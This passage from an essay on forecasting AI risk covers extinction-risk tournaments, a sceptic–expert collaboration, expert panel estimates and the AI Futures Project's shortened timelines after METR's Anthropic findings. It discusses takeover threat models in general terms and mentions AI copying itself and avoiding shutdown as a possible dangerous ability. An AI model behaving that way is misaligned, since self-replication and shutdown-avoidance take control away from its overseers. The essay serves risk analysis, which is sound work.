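| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
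| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On each of the four questions, the likelihood ratio favours the experts by a factor of two to four. The questions weren't independent, because all four results came from language models improving faster than people expected. The true combined ratio is therefore probably much closer to the figure for a single question than to the product of all four, which is about 65 and would be overwhelming if the questions were independent.

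The experts' 3% is also not necessarily the better estimate of extinction. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and both were too optimistic about technology for fighting climate change. Individual forecasters did no better than a rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. Their accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risk. Someone who underestimated AI's mathematical ability has good reason to raise their probability that people will build a superintelligence, but has learned much less about what its goals would be.

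Later forecasts also underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several sets of forecasts with what happened. In a survey from December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems. AI solved one of those problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than the median forecast. Todd had done only a little better, giving a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. Leaders of AI companies were usually slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to happen in six to 18. Most forecasters were right, though, to expect little effect on GDP or employment by now.

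### Why sceptics and worried people disagree

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why the tournament's two sides still disagreed so much. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how they recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 domain experts who were concerned about AI. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, debated online and on video calls, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

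Sceptics and people concerned about AI risk estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' arguments contributed little to that fall. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to growing public and political attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

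Misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Nor did they disagree about whether powerful AI was coming. The sceptics put a 90% chance on AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100, and the concerned group put it at 88%. Dividing each group's estimate of catastrophe by its chance of powerful AI gives a rough figure for the remaining steps:

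sceptics: 0.12% ÷ 0.90 ≈ 0.13%

concerned: 20% ÷ 0.88 ≈ 23%

Medians don't strictly divide like this, but the later steps clearly account for nearly all of the gap, a factor of about 170. Some of that may still be about capability, because powerful AI in this sense isn't necessarily a superintelligence. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked by what year AI would have displaced humans as the main force shaping the future, the median answers were 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. (A reader pointed out that people could interpret this question in several ways. It might include a future in which people willingly follow the advice of AI systems that serve them well.)

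The groups also disagreed about how often AI would develop dangerous goals, whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond. The unbounded-capability argument applies to the second question. A concerned participant who accepts it can be nearly certain that an advanced AI could kill everyone, while a sceptic who thinks eight billion people in scattered places are hard to kill will think this much less likely.

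The two groups also started from different comparison classes. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group thought of what happened to other large animals when humans arrived. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps but said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities. That demand is sensible for most technologies but works badly for a danger that gives no warning, and the dispute is partly about whether AI is such a danger.

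The disagreement shrank when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and included other severe harms, such as a collapse in population or well-being. The sceptics' median for this question was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Several sceptics thought even their low estimates were worryingly high, and one said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

### The expert panel in 2026

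The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes the institute's newer project, a three-year survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its ninth round, in May and June 2026, asked about a catastrophe in which AI causes more than 10% of the people alive to die within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers in two scenarios, one where AI is only a capable assistant by 2030 and one where it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

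| By the end of | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The experts' estimate of the risk over the century is five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress, so they think capability matters a great deal. But even when told to assume AI as good as the best humans by 2030, they gave a catastrophe on this scale only a one-in-ten chance, mostly because they doubted the other steps in the chain. Some expected smaller disasters to make governments intervene before a larger one. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least one event by 2050 that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage.

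These figures aren't directly comparable with the tournament's. A disaster that kills a tenth of humanity is more likely than extinction, but the survey question excludes cases where an AI takes power permanently without killing that many people.

The panel's tenth round was about benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* lists a ten-year increase in life expectancy among the possible gains from rapid progress. So the same assumption about AI's abilities raised the panel's forecasts of both very good and very bad outcomes.

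### The AI Futures Project's November update

The AI Futures Project is the research group behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within about a year. On 10 November 2026, the group sharply shortened its forecasts. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) focuses on two milestones. A *superhuman AI researcher* is roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. A *top-expert-dominating AI* is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is close to superintelligence as defined here.

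In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected a superhuman AI researcher sooner than anyone else in the group, gave only a 50% chance of one arriving before 2029. In November, everyone who signed the update thought one would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately and substantially slowed progress. They gave a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI would arrive before 2028.

METR's investigation of Anthropic was the biggest single reason. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese report on the update, notes that the company's score on METR's index had been rising by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and by about 29 since. That is about 1.9 times as fast, and if AI accounts for 80% of the increase, as METR guessed, its contribution alone is a speed-up of

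1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

Lifland and colleagues settle on an estimate of 1.7 for the speed-up from AI, which is about five months ahead of the forecast in *AI 2027*. In August, Kokotajlo's version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

They then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

| What the method extends | Estimated arrival |
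|---|---|
| Recent progress in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| The extra speed-up from each point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Employees' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Simulated futures that match the 1.7 speed-up | February 2027 |

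Most of these extend a measured trend, but a trend gives a date only after someone decides what level is enough. Nobody has seen a superhuman AI researcher, so nobody knows what score one would get. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the group had already acknowledged that it was unclear what time horizon an AI would need to replace human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

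The February date comes from keeping the August model and discarding the simulated futures that don't fit METR's finding. That is the right way to update if the model is sound. But the finding had less than a 4% chance under the model, which is also evidence that something in the model is wrong, in which case the few remaining futures may be a poor guide. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake and reached no strong conclusion. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the estimates became later.

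Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, disputes how much of the acceleration came from AI. METR didn't rule out that the computing power researchers use to test ideas played a large role. Tadepalli thinks Anthropic very probably increased this computing power faster than usual, since more productive researchers have more experiments to run. Doubling the growth rate of computing power for experiments would speed up overall progress by a factor of about 1.24 without any extra help from AI.

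Employees' reports may also exaggerate. In informal polls at Anthropic, the reported speed-up reached 12 times in October. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that the company would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best AI. At OpenAI, the median researcher would give up 40% of the staff, or 30% of the team's computing power, to use the best models instead of GPT-5.2, which implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. That figure leaves out the help GPT-5.2 already gave, so the comparison is somewhat unfair, but the gap between 1.3 and 7 is large and the Anthropic polls look like the weaker evidence.

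The forecast of AI that beats experts at nearly everything needs a further step, from a superhuman AI researcher to the more general system. If "probably" means a 70% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, then a 35–65% chance of the more general system before 2028 implies a 50–93% chance that the researcher would lead to it by the end of 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, also expects that step to be quick, although he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. METR's report contains no evidence about that step. As Tadepalli points out, people who expect superintelligence to take longer often think that AI will need data from outside AI research, which may be slow to collect. Anyone who replies that a good enough AI researcher would get round this is making the unbounded-capability argument again, and needs to support it for each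 field.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) shortened his timelines a lot but raised his probability of an intelligence explosion only moderately. Progress at about twice the old rate is evidence against the view of some economists that a shortage of computing power would already have prevented such a speed-up, but the shortage could still limit progress later.

The update is also mainly about dates. In the three-step example, raising the chance that somebody builds a superintelligence from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the overall probability from 4.5% to 8.1%. An early arrival might raise the other numbers too, because it leaves less time to make the system safe. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, but METR's measurements of speed neither support nor undermine that claim.

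### Making a forecast testable

People who forecast extinction can be tested only on their predictions about earlier events, and the most useful predictions for this are the ones they disagree on. Suppose one forecaster gives an event an 80% chance of happening by next summer and another gives it 20%. If it happens, the likelihood ratio is 4 in favour of the first forecaster, and an observer who had trusted them equally should now think there is an 80% chance that the first forecaster's view is the better one. If both had said 90%, the ratio would be 1 and the observer would have no new reason to trust one over the other.

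Forecasters also have to write the prediction down beforehand and agree how to score it. A common method is to square the difference between the probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. In this example, the two would get 0.04 and 0.64. Writing a prediction down also lets other people check it. The AI Futures Project's August model is public, for example, so anyone can see that the project did not expect METR's result.

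The group has scored its own predictions before, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). It found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and later raised that figure to about 75%. That is a respectable result for such an aggressive forecast. Some individual predictions were too cautious, though. According to Todd, the largest AI company was predicted to be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

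An average like 65% can obscure how the most important prediction is faring. One critic noted that the figure mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centre construction, and that by the group's own estimate, AI's effect on the speed of research was only 17% of what the group had predicted for that point. If METR is right, this effect was ahead of the scenario by November. Anyone testing the idea of an intelligence explosion should score it separately.

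Good intermediate questions about catastrophe are hard to find. The sceptics and concerned experts in Rosenberg and colleagues' study spent weeks looking for questions that would have answers by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups' forecasts, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

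The later steps also depend on how governments and the public react, and forecasters who are good at predicting AI may not be good at predicting that. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, revisits Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*. The scenario's technical predictions mostly held up, but most of its political and cultural ones didn't. The 2027 dispute could be tested more sharply if Tadepalli and the AI Futures Project each wrote down how soon after AI takes over AI research they expect it to outperform experts in fields where data is scarce. If it did so within months, that would count heavily against one of them.

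### Expecting to be more worried later

Some people expect AI to start doing all of its own research and say they will be worried if it does, but they aren't very worried yet. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that they should already be more worried, because anyone who knows which way new evidence will change their view on average should change it now.

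The reason is that today's credence has to equal the average of the credences a person might have later, weighted by how likely each one is:

credence now = P(E) × credence if E happens + P(not E) × credence if it doesn't

Suppose someone gives a catastrophe a 5% chance. They also think there is a 50% chance that AI will automate AI research within two years, and that they would then raise their estimate to 20%. Even if they would lower it to zero otherwise, the average is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 0%, or 10%. So 5% is too low, unless they are wrong about how likely automation is or how much it should raise their estimate. If they would lower it only to 4%, their estimate today should be 12%.

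Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of consistent forecasts. A sceptic has a credence of 1% and picks a question with a 20% chance of a worrying answer. That answer would raise the credence to 3.37%, and the other would lower it to 0.41%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two results average 1%, so the sceptic has no reason to change the credence before learning the answer.

A forecaster can have the right credence now and still think they will probably be more worried later. Someone at 10% might expect a 90% chance of rising to 11% and a 10% chance of falling to 1% after a breakthrough in safety. The average, weighted by probability, is still 10%. A forecaster who raises an estimate several times in a row may therefore have made no mistake. The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five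 years later than its previous model had, and its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's date from late 2029 to mid-2028.

Carlsmith thinks people often break the rule because a danger they accept in theory doesn't feel real until they see it. Mowshowitz made a similar complaint about the reaction to METR's report. He asked what people had expected METR to find inside Anthropic, given what the company had already said about its progress, and said they should have made many of these updates months earlier. His criticism is fair to anyone who had expected the acceleration and waited for METR to confirm it, but less fair to the AI Futures Project, whose model had given such a finding less than a 4% chance.

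The rule also applies to good news. Tadepalli finds people's updates "suspiciously asymmetric", and thinks Google DeepMind's return to the frontier, apparently without a speed-up like Anthropic's, is evidence that AI's help with research isn't yet decisive. If METR's finding made someone more worried, a finding of no acceleration should have made them less worried, and they should be able to say by how much.
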